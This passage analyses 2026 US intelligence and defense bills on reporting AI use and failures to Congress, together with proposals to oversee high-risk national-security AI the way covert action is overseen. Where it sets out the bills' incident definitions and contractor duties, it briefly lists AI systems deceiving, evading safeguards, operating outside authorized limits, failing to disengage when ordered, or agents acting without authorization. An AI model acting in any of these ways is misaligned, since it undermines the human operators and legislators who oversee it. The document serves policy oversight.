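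The rules after that are much less strict. The Director must issue "appropriate" guidance, with no deadline, and must "consider" controls such as logging every action an agent takes on intelligence information, finding ways to reverse unauthorized actions, and monitoring for unexpected behavior. The Director could consider logging, decide against it, and still comply with the law. Logging should not be left to the Director's discretion, because nobody could investigate an agent's conduct afterward without the logs.

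The same section would make agencies track AI "incidents", but it limits these to compromises of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the usual categories in computer security. An agency would have to record an incident if hackers corrupted a model, but it could reasonably conclude that the section did not apply if an intact model mistook a wedding convoy for a militant one.

Section 707 concerns the danger that the agencies' own AI could accidentally help start or worsen a crisis. IARPA would study cases such as an analysis that overlooks an innocent explanation, or an operation that moves too fast for anyone to verify the output, and then simulate some of them. The work must begin within 90 days, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so IARPA could lawfully not start if it lacked funding. The briefing is due by day 180, so the committees might hear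 the results of about three months' research. A parallel study under Section 708, on attacks by hostile AI systems, has the same timetable and funding condition.

Section 710 would require the NSA's director to brief the committees on how many flaws AI systems are finding in widely used software. When an agency discovers such a flaw, an interagency process weighs whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. The director would also have to report whether the number of flaws is straining that process. The briefing would give the committees a figure for what AI is producing, which the novel-use reports would not.

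### The House bill follows the money

H.R. 9624 focuses mainly on expanding the agencies' use of AI. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) says its bill would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber missions, create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, and expand the NSA's AI Security Center. The bill would also strengthen requirements for sharing information on AI threats and safety, according to the committee's summary, which lists nothing like the Senate's novel-use reports or its targeting review.

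The House bill would write into law the post of chief AI officer for the intelligence community, to which the Senate bill assigns several duties, including incident tracking. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the post does not exist in statute and that it is unclear whether anyone holds it now. The previous administration had appointed someone. If Congress passed the Senate's duties without the House's officer, agencies could miss deadlines because nobody was responsible for meeting them.

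The House bill does more on budgets. It would forbid agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees and require a full and accurate cost for every program, project and activity in the national intelligence budget. According to Federal News Network, the bill states that agencies leave a "significant" amount of spending out of the documents they give the committees. It also states that only one agency has received a clean financial audit, although audited statements have been required since 2014.

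Budget records could expose some programs that the Senate's reports would miss. An agency can dispute whether a tool is novel, but it still has to pay for it, and a committee aide who finds an unexplained contract can ask about it. This works best for a tool with its own budget line. A frontier model rented as part of a large computing contract may never be listed separately, and its price would reveal little about how people use it.

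The House bill would also give the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement powers that inspectors general at cabinet departments have, including the power to make arrests. The current inspector general, Christopher Fox, supports the change and argues that the lack of these powers has held back oversight. The powers would help most in cases of fraud or obstruction. An inspector investigating a badly tested model would have more need of technical staff.

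### Senator Schiff's bill on surveillance data

S. 4402, the U.S. Senate's *To require a report on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), is much narrower but more detailed. It concerns information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the surveillance court. When the government spies on a foreigner, it often picks up Americans' messages too. "Minimization" rules limit how agencies may keep and share what they learn about those Americans, in part by masking their identities. Unminimized information is raw material to which agencies have not yet applied those rules.

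Within 120 days of the bill becoming law, the Attorney General and the Director would have to report every use of AI that has access to such raw material. For each one, they would have to give:

- the system's name, function and purpose;
- how the agency tested it before adoption and how it monitors the system now, including the arrangements for human review;
- who developed, trained or intentionally modified it;
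- the data used for training, the model's suitability for the job and its documented limitations;
- when it first got access to the raw information, what access it has and which other data it uses;
- whether officials had reported it to the same recipients before and, if so, whether the surveillance court had ruled on it.

The final item, which may be the most revealing, would produce a list of every AI system that agencies had already run on raw intercepts without informing the report's named recipients. The bill names the two intelligence committees, the Judiciary committees of both chambers, and the presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeals court. Including the judges matters because they otherwise depend on the government's lawyers to describe the technology, and officials have described it wrongly before.

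The bill also requires a public version of the report on two government websites. The report is due only once, but before giving any future AI system access to the raw material, the Attorney General and the Director would have to send the same recipients a notice and an assessment of whether the use is legal.

An agency would find this bill harder to evade than Section 705, because "all use" would prevent it from leaving out a system on the grounds that it isn't new or important. Software that only transcribes or translates intercepted calls would probably count, so the first report could be long and include some routine detail. That seems better than letting agencies decide which systems matter.

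The bill has several gaps. The NSA does much of its spying on foreigners abroad under a presidential order, outside the 1978 act, and the notices would not cover AI that reads only that material or AI that searches location data bought from commercial brokers. The bill doesn't specify whether a new version of an existing model is a "future" system, so an agency could replace the model behind a familiar product name without sending a notice. It also sets no waiting period, so officials could send a notice and switch on the system the same day, though the judges would know about it the next time the government asked them to approve its procedures.

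Schiff introduced the bill on April 27, 2026, and it had no cosponsors in June, according to PolicyRisk's *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence*. In late August, ModernAction still listed the bill's latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### The fight over S. 4615

The Senate committee approved S. 4615 by 14 votes to 3. All nine Republicans, four Democrats and the independent Angus King voted for it. Democrats Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Jon Ossoff voted against it.

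Supporters in both parties present the bill as a gain for oversight. The committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, praised the bill's oversight of AI in *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a 2026 release from his office. Kelly, a Democrat whose amendments produced the sections on novel uses, targeting, labels and escalation, argued that Congress should understand how agencies use AI and build in safeguards "before problems arise". Five Republicans, including Chairman Tom Cotton, instead emphasized the bill's limits on domestic intelligence work, which they said had expanded improperly under President Biden, and a new duty to tell the committees about major changes in intelligence sharing with Israel.

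Wyden called the bill "a dramatic retreat from years, and in some cases decades, of congressional oversight". He objected that it would end Senate confirmation for several posts, including the top lawyers at the CIA and the Director's office, who advise on whether secret activities are legal. He also objected that it leaves out whistleblower protections that the committee had approved in earlier years, some of them five years in a row. An amendment to restore them failed 8 to 9, with every Republican opposed. The Senate Intelligence Committee report records those votes but gives no reasons for them.

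Wyden welcomed one whistleblower provision in the bill. When a whistleblower plans to approach the intelligence committees, the inspector general would have seven days to explain how to do so securely. Wyden still worries about employees who fear retaliation and don't want their agency's director to see the details of their complaint.

Committee members also disagreed over the classified annex, the secret part of the bill package that covers particular activities and their budgets. Cotton ruled that two of Wyden's amendments to the annex had missed the filing deadline, and the committee voted 9 to 8 to set aside Wyden's appeal. Wyden said he had filed them five days before the meeting and could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in more than 25 years. Wyden and Heinrich said they voted no because of this process and the activities themselves. They could not name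 the activities in public, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI is involved.

Wyden's charge describes the AI title poorly. That title would require several reports where the agencies now owe none, and Wyden's written dissent does not criticize it. The charge fits the rest of the bill better, and the loss of the whistleblower protections could weaken the AI reports too. If an agency words its inventory so broadly that a dangerous tool never counts as novel, the committees will probably find out only if someone who works with the tool tells them.

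Section 616 gave the two sides more to disagree about. It repeals or trims eighteen older provisions, most of them requirements for reports or briefings, which the committee calls "unnecessary, outdated, or duplicative". That plainly describes some of them, such as a requirement for briefings on an innovation unit that the bill would abolish and a provision concerning a study of the economic effects of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It less clearly describes others, such as a report on exemptions from cybersecurity rules for national security systems, the kind of network on which secret AI runs, and a report on protecting the civil liberties of Chinese Americans. None of the eighteen is specifically about AI, so the repeals do not cancel out the new AI reports. But the committee defends the whole list in a single sentence, and a line of explanation for each provision would have made its case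 easier to accept.

### What could still change

S. 4615 went onto the Senate's calendar in May and was awaiting a full Senate vote as of its last recorded action. The House committee approved H.R. 9624 by voice vote on July 20, and BillTrack50's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no later action. Either bill could still become law. Congress passed each of the last four intelligence authorizations as part of that year's defense act, after House and Senate negotiators agreed on a common text.

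Provisions can be dropped in those negotiations. The House committee's bill last year contained major reforms to how agencies use publicly available information, but none reached the final law, according to Federal News Network. The Senate's AI reporting requirements could also be dropped this year, since the House committee's summary shows no matching provisions for its negotiators to defend.

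## What would the defense bills of 2026 make the Pentagon report?

Two versions of the annual defense act for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon tell Congress more about AI systems that fail, which current reporting requirements barely cover. They are the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) and H.R. 8800, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The armed services committees sent both to the floor on June 15, 2026. Several senators had introduced separate bills on military AI in the weeks before, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares those bills.

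These are the duties in the two defense bills that bear most directly on how the Pentagon's AI is used and how it fails:

| Duty | Trigger | Who receives it | Deadline | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents (House, sec. 1502) | Incident or weakness | A designated Pentagon official | "Prompt" | Not specified |
| Incident program (House, sec. 1502) | Calendar | Defense committees | Yearly, 2027–2031 | Unclassified, optional classified annex |
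| AI in decisions to use force (House, sec. 1524) | Policy update | Defense committees | Interim report at 180 days; briefing 30 days after the update; reports twice a year through 2032 | Classification not specified |
| Speed of adding new models (House, sec. 1523) | Calendar | Defense committees | Yearly, fiscal 2027–2030 | Classification not specified |
| Risks at AI contractors (Senate, sec. 1634) | Contractor learns of an acute risk | Secretary of Defense, then the armed services committees | 72 hours, then 7 days | Classification not specified |
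| Contractor reporting rules (Senate, sec. 1634) | The bill becomes law | Defense committees | One year | Unclassified, optional classified annex |
| Security of AI agents (Senate, sec. 1642) | Calendar | Defense committees | January 15 and April 15, 2028 | Briefings |
| Attacks on AI systems (Senate, sec. 1645) | Calendar | Defense committees | March 1, 2028, then yearly to the end of 2030 | Briefing at the "appropriate" classification |
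| Use of GenAI.mil (Senate, sec. 1643) | Calendar | Defense committees | April 1, 2027, then yearly through 2029 | Briefing |

### The House incident program

Section 1502, which Just Security says Representative Sara Jacobs championed, would create one program for reporting AI failures across the whole department. It would cover development, testing and purchasing as well as use in operations. An event would count as an incident if an AI system:

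- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its authorized limits or its safety, legal or mission guardrails;
- materially degrades a mission in real or realistic conditions;
- fails to respond when an operator tells it to disengage;
- could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm, even if it caused none;
- behaves in a way that raises concerns about control and autonomy.

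This is much broader than the definition in the Senate's intelligence bill, which covers only security breaches. If a targeting model mistook a wedding convoy for a militant one, the mistake would be a reportable incident even if an officer caught it before anyone fired. Near misses are worth collecting because they are presumably far more common than disasters and can expose the same faults. The program would also collect "vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit or that could lead to unsafe behavior.

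The bill would require the Secretary to order "prompt" reporting to a designated official, but it does not specify who must report or within how many hours. It would also create a protected channel for good-faith reports by service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors. The department could not punish them solely for making a report.

People in secret programs may find that channel hard to use. The Secretary would have to write procedures for protecting classified information, but the bill doesn't give the designated official access to every compartment. If an analyst in a special access program filed a report, the official might not be legally allowed to read all of it. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to put the official, or a cleared deputy, on every access list.

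The official would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the department, within one program or only locally. For the most serious category, the department must write a corrective plan and confirm that any fixes are in place before it goes on using the system. The bill requires no further action for a local incident, so managers would have a reason to argue that their incident was local. The committees would at least receive the number of reports in each category and could ask questions if almost all of them were in the lowest one.

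Congress would receive a yearly report of totals, trends, corrective actions and recommendations, but not the files. The report would describe an incident only if it killed or injured a member of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force. If a faulty model contributed to the deaths of forty civilians, the report could lawfully count the event in its totals without describing it. This is the program's worst gap, and adding a few words would close it. Just Security finds a similar weakness across the Senate's military AI bills, few of which specifically require anyone to monitor or report civilian harm.

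One objection to the program is that contractors may withhold unfinished models. If a company lets the Pentagon try an early version, the department could record ordinary faults as incidents, so the company might wait until it has fixed the embarrassing ones. The department would then start testing later and know less about how the system fails.

The bill partly addresses this objection by emphasizing non-punitive reporting, protecting proprietary information and barring adverse contract action based solely on a good-faith report. But the Pentagon could still reject a model because of the fault described in the report, and it should be able to. Recording faults found during planned tests separately from failures in use would address the objection better. The bill already limits one of its six categories to real or realistic conditions, but a fault in a laboratory could still count under the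 others.

The Senate bill would similarly establish a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The association also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that the bill puts in charge of realistic testing. A repository can record only the failures that somebody notices, and with fewer testers the department would probably discover more of them in combat.

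### A ten-day warning from contractors

The fastest notice to Congress that either bill would require concerns companies. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate bill would apply to a contractor that holds or seeks at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. It would also apply to a contractor that meets the contract threshold and uses a model from a company that meets the research threshold, so a frontier developer could not avoid the rules by selling through a large defense firm.

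These contractors would have to describe their security practices and most powerful models to the Secretary of Defense when they bid, then certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report to the Secretary "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, evading safeguards and taking unauthorized action.

A contractor that learned of an "acute national security risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who would then have seven days to tell the two armed services committees in Congress. For example, if a foreign government stole the weights of a model the contractor supplies (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), the Secretary would have to tell the committees which model was affected, how the theft probably happened, what it might do to military operations and what anyone was doing about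 it. The Secretary would also have to update them as more became known.

A contractor could still decide that an event was serious but not acute. The theft of a model would almost certainly count as acute, but a model that often confused civilian trucks with military ones might not. The section would also exclude a small company that builds its own targeting model and has always spent far less than $1 billion on research. The House program would cover both the truck errors and the small company, so the two proposals work better together than alone.

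The seven-day notice would not go to the intelligence committees, although an intelligence agency may be running the same model. The Secretary would have to pass the contractor's warning to the NSA's AI Security Center, so part of the intelligence community would hear of it. Sending the intelligence committees a copy of the notice would take almost no extra work.

### Approvals, waivers and exemptions

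Reports on autonomous weapons leave out much of the AI that helps people decide whom to attack. Section 1524 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would cover some of it. Within a year, the Secretary would have to update the department's policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports decisions to use force. This decision-support AI includes systems that develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend an attack.

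The department would then report twice a year on the "systems and use cases" it had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended each one or ordered further review. These reports would be the closest thing in either bill to a running list of the military's targeting AI. A committee aide could compare successive reports and ask why a system had gone from approved to restricted.

The list would include only systems that the department had reviewed under its new policy, and the department would write the criteria for which systems need a review. Programs already running could continue in the meantime. The first informative list might therefore arrive more than a year after the bill became law, and the bill doesn't say whether any of the list must be unclassified.

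Section 1647 of the Senate bill would instead write into law one review before prototyping and another before use in the field. An approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". That saves work when a drone gets a new battery, but the approval could also carry over to a drone with a new AI model, which then might not appear as new in the yearly reports on autonomous weapons.

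Section 1647 would also require these systems, as far as practicable, to keep records of target selection data, their decision logic and what the operators did. The records would have to be good enough to review an attack afterward. They would not go to Congress automatically, but without them neither a committee nor an inspector could establish much about a disputed strike.

The senators' separate bills differ most over exceptions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but would let the Secretary waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances". Just Security says the Secretary would have to show that the system made errors no more often than a trained person doing a similar job.

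That comparison would be more useful to an overseer than most of the reports in the defense bills, and it is possible to make. During early testing of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow, its accuracy fell to 30 percent. An overseer who saw those numbers would know to ask where the military planned to use the system.

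The Senate defense bill adopts Slotkin's ban but drops the waiver. This limits weapons more strictly, but it also removes the demonstration of error rates that came with the waiver. Congress could keep the stricter ban and still require the department to report error rates for the systems it permits.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, the main source of Section 1647, would allow exemptions from legal and review requirements. One exemption covers weapons that the Secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and that a person continuously supervises. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of the intended use, and the exemption would apply only if Congress did not object. None of the scheduled reports would give Congress such a say before use, but a busy committee might let the exemption through by not responding.

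Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of certain high-consequence AI capabilities, but would allow it to delay the notice when immediate disclosure could endanger national security. A delay could protect an operation already underway, but if it lasted too long, the committees would learn about a system only after the military had come to depend on it. The bill would also require documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses, so a late notice could still lead to a proper investigation.

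### More about office chatbots than secret models

Much of the new reporting would concern how widely and quickly the Pentagon adopts AI. Section 1643 would require yearly briefings to the defense committees on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The briefings would include average prompt length, the share of sessions that used each model and how often people returned within 30 days. Section 1646 would require another yearly briefing on the models the department plans to add or remove, and notice within 30 days of any change to the plan.

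Neither section covers the separate agreements that put frontier models on classified networks. A committee could therefore learn how many words a typical employee types into a chatbot but not which model helps select targets. The same questions would work well for the classified networks: which models are available, how many people use them, and for what kinds of mission. The department could answer in a classified annex, and it would have to collect this information anyway to manage the networks competently.

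Some reports required by the House bill would measure speed. Section 1523 sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, including on classified networks where appropriate, and requires a yearly report to Congress on progress toward that goal. The department would score very well on this measure if it approved every model within a week, even if it missed the models' faults. The section also requires a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, and the committees should ask for the registry as well.

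Section 1086 would require reports on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, starting 90 days after the bill became law and continuing every 180 days for two years. The reports would cover lessons from combat and how long it takes to turn them into new training, purchases or software. They would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. Knowing how quickly the military updates a drone's software is useful, but the bill wouldn't require the Pentagon to report how often an update made things worse.

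The Senate's rules for AI agents are more promising. Section 1641 would create a searchable registry of approved agents across networks with different security levels. Section 1642 would require binding standards for monitoring agents, reporting abnormal behavior and responding when an agent acts without authorization. The Senate's intelligence bill leaves such controls optional. Congress would get briefings, not the registry itself, but an inspector with access could use the registry to choose a sample of agents to check.

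The public would see little of this reporting. Section 1637 would require the Pentagon to post a yearly report online starting in January 2028, but that report covers competition among AI suppliers. The unclassified reports on incidents and contractors would go to the committees, with no requirement to publish them.

### Asking without a right to an answer

Members of Congress can ask about military AI without waiting for a new reporting law. In October 2026, the ranking members (the senior minority-party members) of two House committees sent a letter requesting a closed briefing on AI in military operations. Officials can discuss secrets in a closed briefing. Members can also use a letter to ask about uses of AI that no reporting requirement covers, and they can send it the week something happens, when the next yearly report may be eleven months away.

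A letter is weak because the officials who receive it can refuse, delay or send someone who knows very little. Ranking members cannot subpoena an answer on their own because they don't control their committees. Letters work best when officials expect the senders to influence next year's budget, or when a refusal would be embarrassing.

Just Security reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the campaign against Iran. In June, a lawsuit against xAI, the Pentagon supplier behind the Grok chatbot, led to an unusually specific public account of AI in a war. In a sworn declaration for the case, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven as the military sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

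Congress as a whole can apply more pressure than two members can. Section 1514 of the Senate bill would withhold 15 percent of the travel money for the Air Force Secretary's office until the Secretary delivered a missile strategy required by last year's act. None of the AI duties in the table carries a similar penalty. Adding one for the incident report or the twice-yearly list of reviewed systems would give the committees a way to respond if the Pentagon failed to deliver it.

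### What could survive

Advocates of tighter rules see the defense act as their best opportunity. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for "robust guardrails" in the act. Just Security welcomes both versions but considers the House text less prescriptive and less unified. It also warns that neither deals adequately with the pace of AI-assisted operations, which may leave people too little time to check the software's recommendations.

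Military commanders say AI tools let them act more quickly and decisively. According to Just Security, the armed forces tend to resist limits on the speed or scale of operations. Concern about speed is a stronger argument against some restrictions than against reporting, because a yearly count of incidents would not delay strikes. Someone would still have to investigate the incidents and write them up, and the Pentagon's responsible AI office would need more staff to do this work.

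Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and the final act may differ from the June committee texts. The House committee approved its version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the Senate committee finished its own on June 10. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying on October 6, when it sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has since described the act as "almost done".

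Incident tracking has the best prospects because both committees put a version of it in their bills. The Senate's framework for autonomous weapons also has support from both parties. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted the Democrats' text into its own draft. The framework overlaps with the House's policy update, so negotiators may keep only one of them. If they choose the framework, they could still attach the House's twice-yearly reports, which fit either approach. The ten-day warning from contractors is at greater risk of being dropped because the House bill's AI sections have no close equivalent.

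## Should Congress treat high-risk AI like covert action?

Most of the reporting duties in the 2026 bills would let an agency start using an AI system before Congress heard of it. American law is stricter about covert action, which normally requires a written presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees before it starts. *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks, 2023) proposed a similar law for the riskiest uses of AI by military and intelligence agencies. A newer proposal from Malik and colleagues would give legislators notice within 72 hours after their government authorizes an autonomous cyber operation.

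### What the President would sign

Deeks's law would start by defining "high-risk" AI. Examples include tools that could start an armed conflict, launch nuclear weapons or use physical force on their own, and tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people. Tools that could cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them would also count. More generally, the definition would cover any tool that poses a significant risk of loss of life, or whose unauthorized disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to the country's diplomatic or military relations.

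The examples are narrower than the test. A model that recommends targets to an officer puts lives at risk, but it falls outside the examples because it doesn't use force on its own. Congress should put the general test in the statute and treat the examples as illustrations. Otherwise, the law would exclude much of the targeting software now in use.

The process would then have three steps:

1. Before an agency uses a high-risk tool, the President signs an "AI Determination". It briefly describes the tool and names the agencies that may use it. It also states that the use is necessary for national security, would not violate the Constitution or U.S. law, and has benefits that outweigh its risks.
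2. "Within a short period of time", the President tells certain congressional committees about the determination.
3. For as long as agencies use the tool, the President keeps those committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures and significant changes in its use.

Congress would need to replace "a short period" with a specific length of time and decide whether the notice must come before deployment. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* ordinarily requires prior notice for covert action. Without that requirement, an agency could deploy the tool on the same day the President signed. The next section of the Code bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the President issues a finding. Deeks's outline has no spending rule, and adding one would make it harder for an agency to deploy first and seek the signature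 later.

Presidential approval could also become a bottleneck. The Pentagon alone counted 378 AI uses in February 2026. If one in ten were high-risk, the President would have to sign about 38 determinations for that department, and would probably stop reading them closely. Deeks suggests that Cabinet-level officials could sign instead and send the determinations to the congressional committees that oversee their departments. That would be quicker, but the President could more easily disown a bad decision. Congress could require the President's signature only for tools that can use force without a person's approval, and let Cabinet-level officials sign the rest.

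Deeks would apply the law only to uses that existing reporting statutes don't cover. This avoids duplicate reports but could leave a gap in reporting on covert action. A finding must name the agencies taking part, but the statute doesn't require it to describe their software. A President could therefore report a covert action properly without mentioning that an AI model had picked the targets. Congress could close the gap by requiring findings to include the same facts about AI as determinations.

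Deeks also raises the possibility of banning AI uses that are likely to influence American politics or public opinion. The covert action law forbids only actions *intended* to do so. The wider ban would rule out, for example, a deepfake that was aimed at a foreign audience but very likely to spread in the United States.

### Why covert action is the model

Deeks chose covert action as a model because Congress has already had to control a dangerous tool that presidents use in secret. The written finding makes one elected official, the president, answerable for the decision. Officials also have to explain why the action is necessary, which encourages them to consider alternatives. A few legislators can question the plan before it begins.

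Some of the benefit would come before Congress was notified. Various administrations have had lawyers from several agencies review draft covert action findings, and Deeks expects a law on AI determinations to produce a similar process. A program office enthusiastic about its new tool would then have to defend it to lawyers with no stake in the program.

The covert action law took years and several versions to reach its present form. Congress wrote it in response to scandals, including those the Senate's Church Committee uncovered in the 1970s and the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used proceeds to support Nicaraguan rebels. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 lecture in which Deeks still favored a presidential sign-off for AI. Deeks argued that people agree more easily on procedures than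 on substantive limits, but expected Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced a larger one.

The 2026 bills fit that forecast, since they would require new reports but not a presidential signature. They are closer to the fallback Deeks described in Just Security, in which a Congress that couldn't agree on a full framework would pass a law requiring only that the executive branch report on its national security AI.

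### Systems that run all the time

Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center doubts that covert action is a good model for AI oversight. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel agrees that reporting would improve on the status quo. But the covert action and war powers laws presume separate, identifiable actions, and an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously in the background. Congress would have to decide which AI-assisted decisions or incidents require a notice.

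Patel is right that notice of every decision would be useless. The military struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours with Maven in use, so at one notice per target, the committees would have received about 500 notices a day.

However, covert action law already covers activities that continue after the President approves them. The U.S. Code requires written notice of any "significant change" in an approved covert action and any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. To decide whether an undertaking is significant, the President must consider six factors, including the risk to life, the money involved and whether it requires wider authority. Deeks's general test for high-risk AI closely follows two of the six. But the law does not explain what would count as a "significant change" to software.

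If a military command had to notify the committees when it deployed a model to rank possible targets all day, they would learn of the model's existence, purpose and test results. Deployment is a fairly clear trigger in this case because somebody has to decide to put the system into service. It works less well for a general-purpose model that is already on a classified network when an analyst starts asking it about targets. The law would have to count the new use as a deployment, even though nobody installed anything.

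A deployment notice also goes out of date, so the committees would need to hear about changes. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests a useful way to define them by having each approval list the modifications an agency may and may not make. The agency could fix security flaws or improve the interface, but it could not adapt the software to a riskier job.

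Deeks's determinations could include the same kind of list. The agency could fix bugs freely but would have to give new notice before it used the targeting model in another war, added a new type of target or removed a human check. Replacing the underlying model should also require notice, since the new one may make different mistakes.

Neither trigger would cover an unaltered system that starts to fail, perhaps because the enemy has repainted its trucks. Such failures call for notice after an incident. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. For military systems, Congress could borrow from the House defense bill, whose definition of an incident includes near misses.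 An incident trigger depends on somebody noticing the failure, so it would be of little use for a program that keeps poor records.

A law could use all three triggers without overwhelming the committees. For most systems, they would receive one notice at deployment, a few about changes, and others only when something went wrong. Patel's objection shows that the triggers need careful drafting, but it isn't a reason to reject notice altogether.

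O'Keefe's own proposal goes well beyond notice. Congress would ban AI by default in certain "Protected Use Cases", and the President would need a new law authorizing each deployment. If Congress did nothing, the system would be blocked, whereas under a notice law it could go ahead. Testing and narrow AI systems would be exempt, and officials or vendors who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

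Requiring Congress to approve each deployment would cause delays, because Congress often takes most of a year to pass a defense act and AI companies replace their best models faster than that. The activities O'Keefe suggests protecting are also mostly domestic, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and intelligence gathering inside the country, so the ban would not cover most foreign targeting or spying unless Congress extended it. A vote on each deployment makes more sense for a few exceptionally dangerous systems than for every system that meets Deeks's test.

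### Who in Congress would understand the notices?

Patel also questions whether members and their staff could judge what they received. An AI system draws on huge amounts of data and produces a stream of results. Patel asks whether Congress would need to see that material, an inventory of it, or case studies and simulations of how the system behaves.

Deeks proposes a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a national security subcommittee. In Just Security, Deeks describes a permanent staff that would act as an in-house think tank on AI and its effects on society. Over several years, such a staff could learn which test results to question. A defense aide who covers a dozen other subjects has little time to do that.

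The outline leaves open whether the new committee would have access to the compartments that the defense and intelligence committees now oversee. Without access, Congress's AI experts would sit on a committee that couldn't see the secrets held by the others. But agencies would probably resist adding another group of people to their access lists.

O'Keefe would instead create a Congressional AI Research Office. It would have majority, minority and shared nonpartisan staff, some with clearances, and secure computers on which members of Congress could try prototypes. The office could advise the committees that already have access, which avoids much of the dispute over jurisdiction. It would also give Congress a source of technical advice that the executive branch doesn't control.

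Neither body would make legislators want to use it. Patel recounts a warning in Deeks's book that Congress may have little interest in oversight because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China. O'Keefe concedes that new experts alone are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber".

### Notice within 72 hours

The proposal by Malik and colleagues is much narrower. It covers AI that can start cyber operations without a person approving each one, when a government uses it for attacks that might affect civilian infrastructure. It excludes purely defensive tools to avoid discouraging governments from using AI to protect their networks.

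Within 72 hours of authorizing the deployment, the government would have to notify a legislative body that has legal access to secrets. The notice would:

- confirm that officials had established which unit deployed the system and which commander was responsible for it;
- confirm that they had assessed whether the attack was proportionate;
- identify the range of targets and the foreseeable collateral effects.

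The notice could omit the classified evidence behind these statements. The overseers would review the case and publish a finding with the classified parts removed.

An official could write those confirmations in ten minutes without having reviewed anything. The overseers would therefore have the power to question, in closed session, the technical staff who carried out the review. They could ask whether a reviewer had read the authorization record, what the reviewer had weighed in judging proportionality, and how senior the approving official was. Malik and colleagues argue that it is much harder to keep a false account consistent through several rounds of questions than to write one.

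Malik and colleagues acknowledge that legislators often avoid this kind of work. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which overseers look for problems, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for someone to complain. Patrols take more effort, so legislators tend to prefer alarms. With a dated notice about one operation, the committee would at least know where to look. Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight, and a busy committee might still file the notice without calling anyone to answer questions. The power to question reviewers would still be useful, and Congress could attach it to other reports, including those on novel uses of AI.

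Malik and colleagues themselves raise a more basic weakness in the proposal. The duty to notify begins only when the government determines internally that a commander is responsible for the system, so an executive that wanted to avoid oversight could decline to make that determination. They would instead attach the duty to the authorization of the operation, which officials can't skip if they want the operation to happen.

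That is an improvement, but someone in the executive branch would still decide whether an operation qualified. Officials might call it defensive to break into a foreign server being used to prepare an attack. They might also have an officer click "approve" every few minutes and argue that the system was no longer autonomous. Extending the law to defensive operations outside the government's own networks would remove the first excuse, and defining what a person must check before approving an attack could address the second.

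Malik and colleagues also apply their framework to three past operations and find that no legislature reviewed any of them beforehand. The cases are Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program that they attribute to the United States and Israel; NotPetya, Russian malware that did an estimated $10 billion in damage; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure. Only Stuxnet offers much support for the proposal. They acknowledge that China has no institution that could have received a notice, and it is hard to imagine Russia's parliament using one to restrain its military.

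### One operation under three rules

Malik and colleagues say that American military cyber operations are reported quarterly, but they overlook a separate duty in the U.S. Code to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. A 72-hour rule would still have a purpose, because its period starts at a different moment from the 48-hour one.

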